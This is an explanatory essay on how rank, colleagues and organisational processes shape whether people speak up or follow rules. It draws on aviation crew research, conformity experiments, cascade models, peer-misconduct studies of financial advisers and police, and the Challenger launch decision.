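| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands, and first officers mostly hinted. Both became more direct as the risk increased. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests, and statements of what the crew needed to do rose from 4 to 16 per cent of first officers' requests. Even at high risk, first officers hinted more often than they made any other kind of request. The difference between ranks was smaller among 376 European pilots, and in one European group the first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Female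 pilots in the United States differed by rank in the same way as the men.

First officers were also tentative about their own actions. When they proposed to do something themselves, they asked the captain's permission 57 per cent of the time, according to Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*. Captains announced what they were going to do in 91 per cent of such cases. The Lubbock first officer's "should I go around?" was also a request for permission.

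Hinting can be a sensible choice. When Fischer and Orasanu asked another 63 pilots to rate the different phrasings, captains considered a first officer's hints more effective than commands or requests for permission. They rated crew obligation statements just as highly, and these are much clearer about what should happen. Remarks of any type scored higher when the speaker gave a reason.

These ratings probably overstate how well hints work. The researchers defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem and kept the crew's atmosphere positive, so a blunt remark that worked could still score badly. The captains were also reading at leisure and knew each remark was meant to get them to do something. In a real cockpit they might be busy. As Kalitta 808 approached Guantanamo Bay in 1993, the flight engineer said, "we're not gettin' our airspeed back there." The captain, who was looking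 for a light that marked the way to the runway, replied, "Where's the strobe?" The aircraft stalled and crashed.

### How the results fit together

In Noort's data, the Kalitta engineer counts as having spoken up. The same remark might not count in the AACN survey, which asked whether people had expressed their concerns completely. The two kinds of evidence therefore differ partly because they define speaking up differently.

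The two studies also use different denominators. Bienefeld and Grote counted occasions, while Noort and colleagues counted accidents and classed a crew as speaking up if it voiced even one concern. Suppose a crew has seven concerns in the last half hour of a flight and an even chance of voicing each one, independently of the others. The probability that it voices at least one is 1 − (½)⁷, or more than 99 per cent. A crew that kept quiet about half its concerns on average would therefore almost certainly count as having spoken up. Noort and colleagues contrast their near-universal result with earlier research in which people raised about 44 per cent of their concerns, but that figure is a share of concerns rather than accidents.

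Accident records also leave out cases where speaking up worked, because no investigator publishes a transcript when a first officer points out a mistake, the captain corrects it and the flight lands safely. A sample of accidents alone therefore makes speaking up look less effective than it is. The same problem affects comparisons over time. After airlines began introducing crew resource management training around 1981, the share of remarks that pointed out hazards fell, while responses to those remarks improved. Crews may have had less need to repeat themselves, or the training may have prevented the accidents in which more talking would have helped.

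Some accidents appear in both the NTSB's study and Noort's, including that of United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The NTSB gives an example that matches this flight, in which the first officer failed to express his concern about the remaining fuel in good time. Noort and colleagues quote a later moment, when the captain said they could not reach a nearby airport and the first officer replied, "We can't make anything." The captain told him to declare an emergency, which earned the top score for listening. By then the engines were failing, so the first officer had spoken up too late for the captain's response to save the aircraft.

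### The speaker's calculation

Speaking and listening are also connected because people consider how a senior will react before they open their mouths. *When Silence Is Not Golden* (2018), a book chapter that draws on a survey of nurses and airline staff, presents this as a comparison between the benefits of speaking up and its perceived personal costs. In simple terms, a person has reason to speak if

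p × H > C

where p is the chance that the listener will hear the concern and act on it, H is the harm this would avoid, and C is the social cost to the speaker.

Suppose a first officer thinks that continuing an approach carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, and gives an accident a weight of 10,000. The expected harm, H, is then 100. A direct challenge has a social cost of 20, and a hint, which the first officer can easily disown, has a cost of 2. The remaining numbers are also invented:

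| Captain | Remark | Chance of being heard (p) | Expected benefit (p × H) | Social cost (C) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Direct challenge | 0.60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Receptive | Hint | 0.30 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Dismissive | Direct challenge | 0.15 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Dismissive | Hint | 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A first officer does best to speak plainly to a receptive captain. With a dismissive captain, a direct challenge is worse than silence, but a hint is slightly better than silence, even though it will fail 19 times out of 20. A researcher reading a transcript of the flight with the dismissive captain would find that the first officer spoke and the captain took no notice, while the first officer might remember deciding that a direct challenge wasn't worth making.

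The calculation also helps explain why people speak late. If the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 5, H becomes 2,000 and a direct challenge is worthwhile even with the dismissive captain. But by then there may be little time left to act on the challenge, so p falls as H rises. On Aeroflot Flight 9981, a co-pilot finally said, "let's…go around", and the captain asked why before agreeing, by which time it was too late.

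In simulated operations run by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, students spoke up far more often when the surgeon encouraged them. This is the best evidence that the expected response matters. Because the experiment was randomised, it is better evidence of cause and effect than Noort's comparison of flights. However, it cannot separate p from C, because a surgeon who asks for opinions seems both more likely to listen and less likely to be annoyed.

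People don't do this arithmetic in a cockpit at 900 feet, and they probably don't weigh the terms evenly. The captain's irritation is immediate and almost certain, whereas an accident is unlikely. A pilot who keeps quiet shares the danger, but when a nurse keeps quiet, the harm falls on the patient. The speaker also has to guess p, so a captain's willingness to listen doesn't help if the crew expects a rebuff.

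## How do colleagues' habits replace a written rule?

Colleagues' habits replace a written rule when people treat what others do as the real standard for their own work, even if nobody orders them to. A newcomer may copy a shortcut because experienced people seem to know it is harmless, or go along with it unwillingly because refusing would cause trouble. Doctors had been ignoring the ban on telephone orders long before the researcher in Hofling's experiment rang the nurses. The best workplace evidence, from financial advisers and police officers, suggests that colleagues affect how often people break rules, but usually by a modest amount.

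### Going along with a wrong majority

In his conformity experiments of the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each volunteer sat with six to eight people who were secretly working for Asch. In some rounds, these people all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 volunteers gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, although people who did the task alone hardly ever made a mistake.

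Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant answered fifth in a group with five actors. In six of the ten rounds, the actors all chose the same wrong line. In those rounds, participants who were not paid for accuracy gave a wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, ranging from 10 per cent in one round to 47 per cent in another. When the actors chose correctly, almost nobody made a mistake.

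Franzen and Mader paid all participants 20 Swiss francs and offered about half of them another franc for each correct answer. Those offered the extra money had an error rate of 25 per cent. Money therefore weakened the group's influence without removing it, though a larger sum might have done more. Payment may also work differently when the right answer is hard to see. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, a cash prize for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one, perhaps because people who badly want to be right but can't tell what is right have good reason to look at what others think. An employer who rewards accuracy might get more people to notice a missing signature, but not necessarily to question a shared judgement about risk.

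The Bern participants also answered five political questions, and the actors' answers moved theirs by 38 percentage points on average. When the actors said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the actors said they should not. However, the participants were students among strangers. Colleagues can do more harm to someone who disagrees with them, but they may also be more tolerant of a person they know well.

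Asch found that planting a single ally who answered correctly cut volunteers' errors to about a quarter of the number they made against a unanimous group. Errors also fell steeply when the dissenter chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice, so part of the benefit came from no longer being alone. But when the ally joined the majority partway through, errors rose again to about their original level. Obedience in Milgram's experiment similarly fell when the two fellow teachers refused to continue. In a workplace, one colleague who openly follows a rule can make it much easier for the next person to do so, as long as that colleague doesn't stop.

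A majority can be small and still influence a person's judgement. In Asch's experiments, a single opponent had little influence, two led participants to err about 14 per cent of the time, and three had nearly as much effect as larger groups. A new employee on a team of four could face as much pressure as one on a team of ten.

### How a habit spreads

Asch's volunteers faced a majority he had already assembled. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of how such a majority might form. In this model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to people neglecting a rule.

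Suppose an office has 100 staff, and each of them must get a colleague's sign-off before releasing work. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must be skipping the sign-off before that person will skip it too. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. On the first day, only the person with threshold 0 skips the sign-off. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins the next day, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. One more person joins each day until the whole office has stopped getting sign-offs.

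If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still skips the sign-off, but nobody else joins after seeing only one person do it. F(1) is 1, so the number of people skipping it stays at one.

The two offices have almost the same average threshold, 49.5 and 49.51, so a manager who surveyed staff attitudes would find no meaningful difference between them. Yet a visitor would probably conclude that one had a rotten culture and the other a single careless employee. It is therefore risky to infer what people privately think of a rule from how many of them break it.

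The good behaviour of the second office is also fragile. If one of the two people with threshold 2 skips the sign-off on a busy day, the other now sees two people skipping it and joins in. That makes three, and the habit spreads to everyone. The process can also run backwards. Suppose all 100 people in the first office skip the sign-off, and the manager swaps the person with threshold 0 for someone who always gets it. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others breaking the rule and goes back to following it. That leaves too few rule-breakers for the person with threshold 98, and so on until everyone gets the sign-off again.

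Real habits are unlikely to disappear so neatly, because people who have skipped a check for a year may have forgotten how to do it or decided it was pointless. Staff also see only some of their colleagues, and pay more attention to a respected senior than to a trainee. Few offices have exactly one person at every threshold, so a change to one person will usually matter less than it does in the model. The model is more useful for explaining why similar teams behave differently than for predicting what a particular team will do.

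### Copying earlier signatures

Granovetter's model does not explain why a person needs to see 30 others skip a check before joining them. The person may feel safer in a crowd, since an employer can hardly dismiss everyone, or may take the crowd's behaviour as evidence. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that treating others' behaviour as evidence could by itself lead sensible people to copy one another and end up wrong. Those three called this an information cascade. It begins when people have seen enough earlier decisions that they rationally ignore their own evidence.

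Suppose reviewers examine a design one after another, and each must approve or reject it. Before anyone looks, the design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer's private opinion is right two times in three. The form shows reviewers the earlier decisions, but not the reasons for them.

The first reviewer has no other information and follows their own opinion. If the second reviewer's opinion conflicts with the first decision, the two cancel out and the odds are even. If we assume that the second reviewer then follows their own opinion, the first two decisions both reveal what the reviewers thought.

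Suppose both approved the design, but the third reviewer thinks it unsafe. Each approval doubles the odds that the design is safe, and the third reviewer's own opinion halves them:

2 × 2 × ½ = 2

The odds are still two to one in favour of safety, so the third reviewer approves. The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have approved in any case, so they learn nothing from that signature. They are then in the same position as the third, so they and every later reviewer approve regardless of their private opinions.

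The probabilities for the first two reviewers are:

| Private opinions | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 | All later reviewers copy the right decision |
| Both wrong | ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 | All later reviewers copy the wrong decision |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9 | The decisions cancel out, and the next two reviewers start afresh |

A split only delays the outcome, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong decision is 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. The group usually settles quickly, with an 80 per cent chance that a cascade has begun after four reviewers.

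The group does better than a single reviewer, who is wrong one time in three, but it wastes most of what its members know. If five reviewers voted without seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be wrong 21 per cent of the time, about as often as the cascade. With 25 independent votes, it would be wrong only 4 per cent of the time. The signed form in this example is therefore only about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent reviewers, however many people sign it.

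In the model, a rule that requires every reviewer to judge independently fails because each reviewer has a reasonable motive for trusting the others, not because anyone is lazy or afraid. In practice the problem may be worse, since a reviewer who expects to copy the previous signatures has little reason to examine the design at all.

A cascade is easier to reverse than one might expect from the number of signatures. Two approvals in a row put the odds that the design is safe at four to one. If a later reviewer has a test result that is right nine times in ten and it indicates danger, that result alone puts the odds at nine to one the other way, and the reviewer should reject the design even if 50 people have approved it. Real reviewers, however, may not realise that 48 of those people were copying. In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory, using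 private signals that were also right two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible, although some participants stuck to their own signal when the odds favoured the group.

### Private doubts

The reviewers in a cascade sincerely think that the group is probably right. But people can also follow a practice that most of them privately think is wrong, when each believes that the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It arises because people know their own doubts but can judge their colleagues' views only by what those colleagues do and say.

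Ten engineers might all skip a test even though eight of them think it matters. Each of the eight sees nine colleagues skipping it without complaint and concludes that nobody would support an objection. Each therefore stays quiet, which gives the other seven the same false impression. If a manager polled them anonymously and announced the result, the habit might end without anyone changing their mind about the test.

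In the early 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students about drinking on campus. The students said they were less comfortable with it than the average student was, which could not be true of all of them. But some of the gap may have come from students describing themselves too favourably, a problem in most surveys of this kind. Announcing survey results can also backfire. If a manager finds and announces that most people do approve of skipping a required test, the few who doubted it will know they are alone.

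People's willingness to report misconduct seems to depend on what they think their colleagues would approve of. *Social embeddedness and organisational justice in a UK police force* surveyed 86 officers in an English county force about descriptions of misconduct. Officers who expected stronger disapproval from their colleagues disapproved more themselves and were more willing to report the misconduct. Most said they would challenge a colleague in most of the situations, but they were somewhat less likely to report one. These results fit the idea that injunctive norms affect behaviour. They could also arise because people tend to assume others share their views, and the survey cannot show whether the officers judged their colleagues correctly.

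### Three factories

Informal rules can operate alongside official ones in a workplace. In one of the earliest studies of this, at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago, an observer sat in a room between November 1931 and May 1932 with 14 men who wired, soldered and inspected banks of terminals for telephone exchanges. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in 1939 that the group had settled on about 6,600 connections as a fair day's work for a wireman, below the company's target of around 7,300. Colleagues called a man who worked faster names such as "rate buster", and might punch him on the upper arm. They called a man who did too little a "chiseler", and one who told a supervisor anything damaging a "squealer".

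The men also swapped jobs, which the company forbade, and smoothed their production figures by reporting less than they had made on good days and more on bad ones. Their immediate supervisor knew about much of this and allowed it.

The men may have limited their output partly for financial reasons, although they enforced the limit through social pressure. The company paid them partly according to the whole group's output, so each would have earned more if everyone had worked faster. But they feared that management would respond by cutting the rate or laying people off, which was plausible during the Depression.

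In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner and his students studied an American gypsum company where most people smoked despite the "No Smoking" signs. The rule came from the company's fire insurer, and neither the managers nor the workers thought of it as their own. Nobody enforced it except when the insurer's inspector was due. Someone would then warn the workers to put out their cigarettes. Gouldner called this a mock bureaucracy, meaning a set of rules that both managers and workers ignore.

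The smoking rule is a doubtful example of peer norms overriding a formal rule. A worker who thought the rule silly and expected no punishment would probably have smoked in an empty building too. Newcomers may have learned from colleagues that the sign meant nothing, but after that they needed no social pressure to ignore it. The warnings before inspections are clearer evidence of a shared habit, because people had to cooperate to make the rule look as if it was in force.

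In 1963, Joseph Bensman and Israel Gerver described a more dangerous practice in an aircraft factory where one of them had worked on the wing assembly line. Workers there had to screw bolts into nuts that colleagues had fixed in place earlier, and sometimes the two did not line up. The proper remedy was to take apart some of the earlier work, but it was quicker to use a tap, a hard steel tool that cut a new thread in the nut so that the bolt would go in. This could weaken the joint and hide the misalignment. Having a tap was so serious an offence that the company could dismiss a worker for it, yet at least half of the workers in a position to use a tap owned one.

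Workers tapped within limits set by their colleagues and foremen. A newcomer first asked an experienced colleague to do it, then learned to do it alone, discreetly and only when other methods had failed. Workers hid the tool from Air Force inspectors. The factory's own inspectors often ignored tapping, and foremen, who had production quotas to meet, tolerated it and sometimes hinted that a worker should do it. When an inspector caught someone, the foreman might lecture the worker sternly, though both understood that the lecture was mostly for show. But a worker who tapped carelessly or too often could get into real trouble with colleagues and foremen.

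A detailed unwritten rule about who could tap, when, and in front of whom had replaced the written ban. New workers learned from peers how to tap and from the foreman that it was acceptable, so rank and peer norms both supported the practice in this factory. But the quotas mattered too. If the foreman had sincerely opposed tapping and still expected the same number of wings, workers might have kept doing it because they could not otherwise finish on time. That would make the ban partly unworkable.

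All three accounts are detailed because the researchers spent months among the people they described. But each covers a single company, and none of the researchers could compare it with an identical company whose workers had different colleagues.

### Influence or shared circumstances?

People who break rules often work beside others who break them, but this does not prove that they influence one another. Dishonest people may choose the same employer. Colleagues also share managers, customers and pay schemes, any of which could push them towards the same behaviour. To separate influence from these explanations, researchers need cases where people get new colleagues for reasons unrelated to honesty.

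In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) used mergers between American financial advisory firms to study whether fraud spreads between colleagues. Suppose two firms with branches in both Boston and Chicago merge. One firm's Boston advisers join colleagues with a record of fraud, while its Chicago advisers join colleagues without one. Both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from their new colleagues.

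The researchers studied 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They measured fraud by written customer complaints about matters such as unauthorised trading or misleading statements, leaving out complaints that arbitrators dismissed or customers withdrew. An adviser was 38 per cent more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if an above-average share of the new colleagues had done so in the three years before it. But only about 1.8 per cent of advisers in the merged firms committed fraud over the same period. Raising that figure by 38 per cent gives roughly 2.5 per cent, so the great majority of advisers who gained such colleagues did not commit fraud.

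The result held up well against other explanations. Dimmock and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations that randomly assigned advisers to branches of their firm, and the largest simulated effect was less than half the real one. Lax supervision doesn't seem to explain the result either, since leaving all supervisors out of the sample made almost no difference and a supervisor's own record of fraud had no clear effect. Poor controls at particular branches would probably have affected the acquired firm's advisers more, because they usually moved into the acquiring firm's offices, but the effect was no weaker for the acquiring firm's own staff. These findings suggest that peers mattered more than rank.

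It is less clear from the study what the advisers learned from one another. They may have come to think that cheating clients was normal, or they may have picked up a technique. When regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, and their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds, which suggests that the learning was at least partly instruction. There was weaker evidence that advisers had more influence on colleagues of a similar age or the same ethnicity, as one might expect if they learned through friendship. The data cover only the frauds that customers noticed and complained about.

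Dimmock and colleagues published the final version in 2018 and reached the same conclusion. In an article for managers that year, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), two of them added that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from colleagues than good behaviour. bobmorris.biz's *Research* puts the increase in the risk of misconduct at 37 per cent for an adviser who meets a new colleague with a history of it, and says each case leads on average to another 0.59 cases. The 0.59 figure matches the sum 0.37 + 0.37² + 0.37³ + ..., which assumes that every case produces 0.37 more. A 37 per cent rise in a small risk does not by itself establish this, so the multiplier is less secure than the comparison between branches.

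Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder (2008) studied vehicle emissions tests in an American state where private garages carried out the inspections. A garage has a reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car passes is more likely to come back. Some inspectors worked at several garages at the same time, and the same inspector passed cars more readily at a lenient garage than at a strict one, adjusting soon after starting there. An inspector's character and knowledge of the rules are the same at both garages, so neither can explain the difference.

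Inspectors who changed garages got not only new colleagues but also a new owner, new customers and new financial interests. An owner could tell inspectors to be generous, or stop giving shifts to one who failed too many cars. Pierce and Snyder's study is therefore strong evidence that the workplace matters, but weaker evidence than the merger study that peers are the reason.

### Police officers and their peers

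Police forces keep long records of complaints and often move officers between teams, which makes them useful for studying peer influence. The behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart followed about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014, comparing officers before and after a change of colleagues. A 10 per cent increase in earlier misconduct among an officer's peers raised the officer's own later misconduct by about 8 per cent.

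PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* compares the increase to adding one accused officer to a group of ten. That would be a rise of ten percentage points, which is much bigger than a 10 per cent rise if few officers have a record, so the comparison may make the effect look smaller than it was. According to PBS, the researchers looked at the three months after a change and counted allegations, which can be false and do not include unreported misconduct. They also found that misconduct fell when fewer colleagues had a record. This is more hopeful than the finding about advisers, because it suggests that moving people away from such colleagues can help.

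The London researchers linked officers who had the same line manager, so a tolerant manager could account for some of the resemblance between them. Researchers studying 3,475 Dallas officers instead linked those who had attended incidents together, using more than a million emergency calls from 2013 and 2014. Officers who worked alongside colleagues with a disciplinary record were no more likely to face discipline themselves. An officer's own past behaviour and the neighbourhood were better predictors.

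These results may be compatible. Two officers who meet at a burglary may have little time to influence each other, whereas colleagues on the same team see one another for months. The Dallas data also included only misconduct that the department had punished, most of it fairly minor. If colleagues mainly learn from one another what they can get away with, a record of punished offences would be poor evidence of that influence.

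*Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* (2019), by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos and colleagues, studied 8,642 Chicago police officers, linking those named in the same complaint. Officers whose co-accused had more history of excessive force were more likely to face such complaints themselves. But this could also be because officers choose like-minded partners, or because those on the same dangerous beat face similar situations. The researchers had no information about beats, so they could not rule out the second explanation.

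*Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* (Frake and Harmon, 2023) followed 11,121 Chicago police officers from 266 academy classes through their careers between 1980 and 2017. Chicago assigns successful applicants to academy classes by lottery, so recruits cannot choose their classmates. Frake and Harmon counted the complaints against each recruit's classmates during training. They compared officers only with others who had trained in the same year with largely the same pool of instructors.

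The average officer's classmates received about 23 complaints during training. After leaving the academy, officers whose classmates had received about 25 more than that attracted 5 per cent more complaints a year. The effect was greatest at first, shrank over about ten years and then levelled off. Officers averaged 0.55 complaints a year, so a 5 per cent increase comes to one extra complaint per officer in about 36 years. Across a force of thousands, that would still add up to many complaints.

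The lottery makes it unlikely that bad recruits found one another. But complaints are an imperfect measure, since people report only some misconduct and the department upheld only about 9 per cent of the complaints it investigated. Frake and Harmon used the total for each class, so a larger class could have a higher score without its members behaving any worse. A complaint also does not show whether the officer knew the rule. The US Department of Justice found in 2017 that only one of six people it asked came close to explaining correctly when Chicago police may legally use force. For officers who didn't know the rule, classmates' habits filled a gap in training more than they replaced a rule. An observer of a police academy in the 1970s noticed something closer to replacement, in that instructors often failed to teach the rules properly because they assumed the cadets would break them later.

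Frake and Harmon suggest that officers who learn early that misconduct is normal keep believing it, even on a clean team. People who break rules rarely talk about it, so an officer who sees no misconduct may assume that colleagues are hiding it. Like pluralistic ignorance, this mistaken belief about colleagues survives because nobody discusses the subject. However, Frake and Harmon did not measure what officers believed, and officers can affect one another in ways that have little to do with what is normal. Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023) also used the Chicago lottery in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, and found that officers were 7 per cent more likely to use force in the week after a former classmate was injured on duty. The injury gave them no example to copy, but it may have made them angry or made the job seem more dangerous.

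Some of the officers whom Frake and Harmon followed later became sergeants who monitored and evaluated others. When a sergeant had a markedly worse complaint record than average, the officers they supervised received about 8 per cent more complaints during that year. The comparison was between the same officers under different sergeants. The department did not assign sergeants at random, but commanders apparently did not consider complaint histories when pairing them with officers. The increase faded after the officers moved to another sergeant. It also appeared mainly before the sergeant had submitted the officer's annual review, with no clear effect afterwards. This timing suggests that officers were adjusting to the person about to grade them, since the increase should have continued after the review if they had simply come to see misconduct as normal. A habit that a sergeant had picked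 up from classmates years earlier could therefore spread through rank.

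## How can an organisation follow its procedures and still drift into danger?

An organisation can drift into danger when its procedures let people accept slightly more risk each time and treat the last accepted level as normal. In the case that gave normalisation of deviance its name, engineers reported the damage they found, analysed it and got formal approval to keep flying. By contrast, the aircraft workers who used a forbidden tap knew the rule and hid the tool from inspectors.

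The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the rocket motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

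### How burnt seals became acceptable

Under the original design, hot gas should not have damaged the O-rings, so any burn was a departure from the specification. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, summarised her study of nine years of decisions about the boosters, which drew on interviews and more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. The same five steps kept recurring:

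1. A test or flight produced a sign of danger, such as a burnt O-ring.
2. Engineers and managers officially acknowledged an increased risk.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched another shuttle.

In the third step, engineers compared new damage mainly with damage they had already accepted. A team that accepts anything up to 20 per cent worse than its worst case so far could, after five rounds, be accepting damage about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as bad as the first case. If the team had kept comparing new damage with the first case, it would have stopped at the second round.

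The pattern was hard to see at the time. On most flights, the boosters were not damaged. When they were, engineers found what looked like a local cause and fixed it, and the next few flights were fine. The shuttle was also a new, reusable kind of vehicle, so everyone expected to make repairs between flights.

The shuttle's early successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance that the first 24 all succeeded. But engineers working on a new machine do have to revise their expectations as they learn how it behaves, and a team that grounded the shuttle after every surprise would rarely have flown it. The people involved can therefore find it hard to tell normalisation of deviance from ordinary learning.

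The clearest warning came from a flight in January 1985. After three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of another shuttle, engineers were alarmed but then reassured themselves that the second seal was undamaged and that Florida was unlikely to have such cold weather again. That July, after more damage, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the Marshall manager in charge of the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row.

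NASA had a way for outsiders to catch this kind of drift. Before each flight, contractors certified their work in writing, and reviewers at successively higher levels examined it. They questioned the engineers aggressively, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, so they depended on the engineers closest to each part to tell them what mattered. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work hides information even when nobody is trying to hide it.

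### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from many of the people who argued about this difference that evening.

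At 8.45 pm Florida time, people in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a telephone conference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would be harder and would seal the joint more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of pushing in a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

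Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his view, and Kilminster would not recommend a launch either. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. But Hardy added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch.

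Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but the Utah group muted its line for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, using photographs of the soot and a sketch of the joint. Each stopped when he saw he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch, without giving the engineers a vote.

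The managers argued, in part, that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. They were using earlier damage to measure a safety margin, although the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all.

In a normal review, Thiokol had to show that its motors were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days later. The change mattered because, with one very cold flight and few relevant tests, nobody could prove either that the seals would hold at 26°F or that they would fail. Uncertainty that would normally have been a reason to wait became a reason to launch.

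The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's reaction had made little difference to him, but he had an obvious motive for saying so. Lund recalled that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. The customer's displeasure was therefore also a kind of evidence that Thiokol might have missed something, just as the captain's "no" was evidence at Lubbock. Rank then determined who at Thiokol would decide. Boisjoly disagreed with the result but accepted that managers had the right to overrule him, and he did not object again when the call resumed.

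Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked for comments and heard none. According to Vaughan, people at the other sites had expected Thiokol to hold firm and did not know that its engineers still objected. Some participants had useful information but kept quiet out of deference, or because they had not worked on the joint recently. In Florida, the Thiokol manager Allan McDonald went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown the motor outside its tested range.

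### Did anyone break a rule?

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which warnings did not reach the top. Around 11.30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the next manager in the launch chain, about rough seas near the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the argument about the seals. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the people making the final decision had known all the facts. It also criticised the repeated waivers and Marshall's habit of keeping problems to itself.

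Vaughan at first thought the controversial decisions were violations, but after checking them against NASA's rules, she concluded that managers had complied. In an extract in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she complains that the Commission treated waivers as a reckless disregard of requirements, when they were a formal NASA procedure. Mulloy defended his silence towards Aldrich in a similar way. No launch rule covered joint temperature, so he believed there was no violation to report and he could settle the matter at his own level.

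Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is probably too strong. Aldrich testified that Marshall and NASA headquarters had reviewed the joint problem in 1985 without involving his office, which he thought violated the documented reporting channels. But he also gave an example that supports her wider argument. NASA required its projects to log every flight anomaly, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. Following the logging rule more strictly would have changed nothing, because people had redefined what the rule covered.

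Challenger is therefore an imperfect example of rank or colleagues overriding a rule. Thiokol's managers could refuse to approve the launch, and pressure from a superior and a customer helps to explain why they gave up that power. But they abandoned the customary standard of proof, and no written rule told them to refuse below 53°F.

The Commission also devoted a chapter to schedule pressure, finding that nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA, which had projected 24 a year by 1990. According to UPI (1986), the Commission suggested that managers may have forgotten that the shuttle was still in a research and development phase. The evening before the launch, Mulloy apparently said something like "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit just before a flight, and that this could ground the shuttle until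 spring.

Pressure to launch on time mattered, but it did not always decide whether NASA launched. Hours before the argument about the seals, NASA had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. There was a recognised limit for crosswinds but not for cold joints. Vaughan thinks the schedule shaped what people assumed was reasonable more than it tempted them to cheat. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that everyone could decide before midnight, when costly preparations would begin. In their hurry they sent out charts they had not checked together, and Marshall's managers found errors in them.

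A harsher reading is that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, while NASA's staff had analysed each flight and declared it safe. Those analyses are better evidence of what people were prepared to defend than of what they privately feared. A manager who avoided looking closely at an expensive problem would have left much the same paperwork as one who sincerely thought it was minor.

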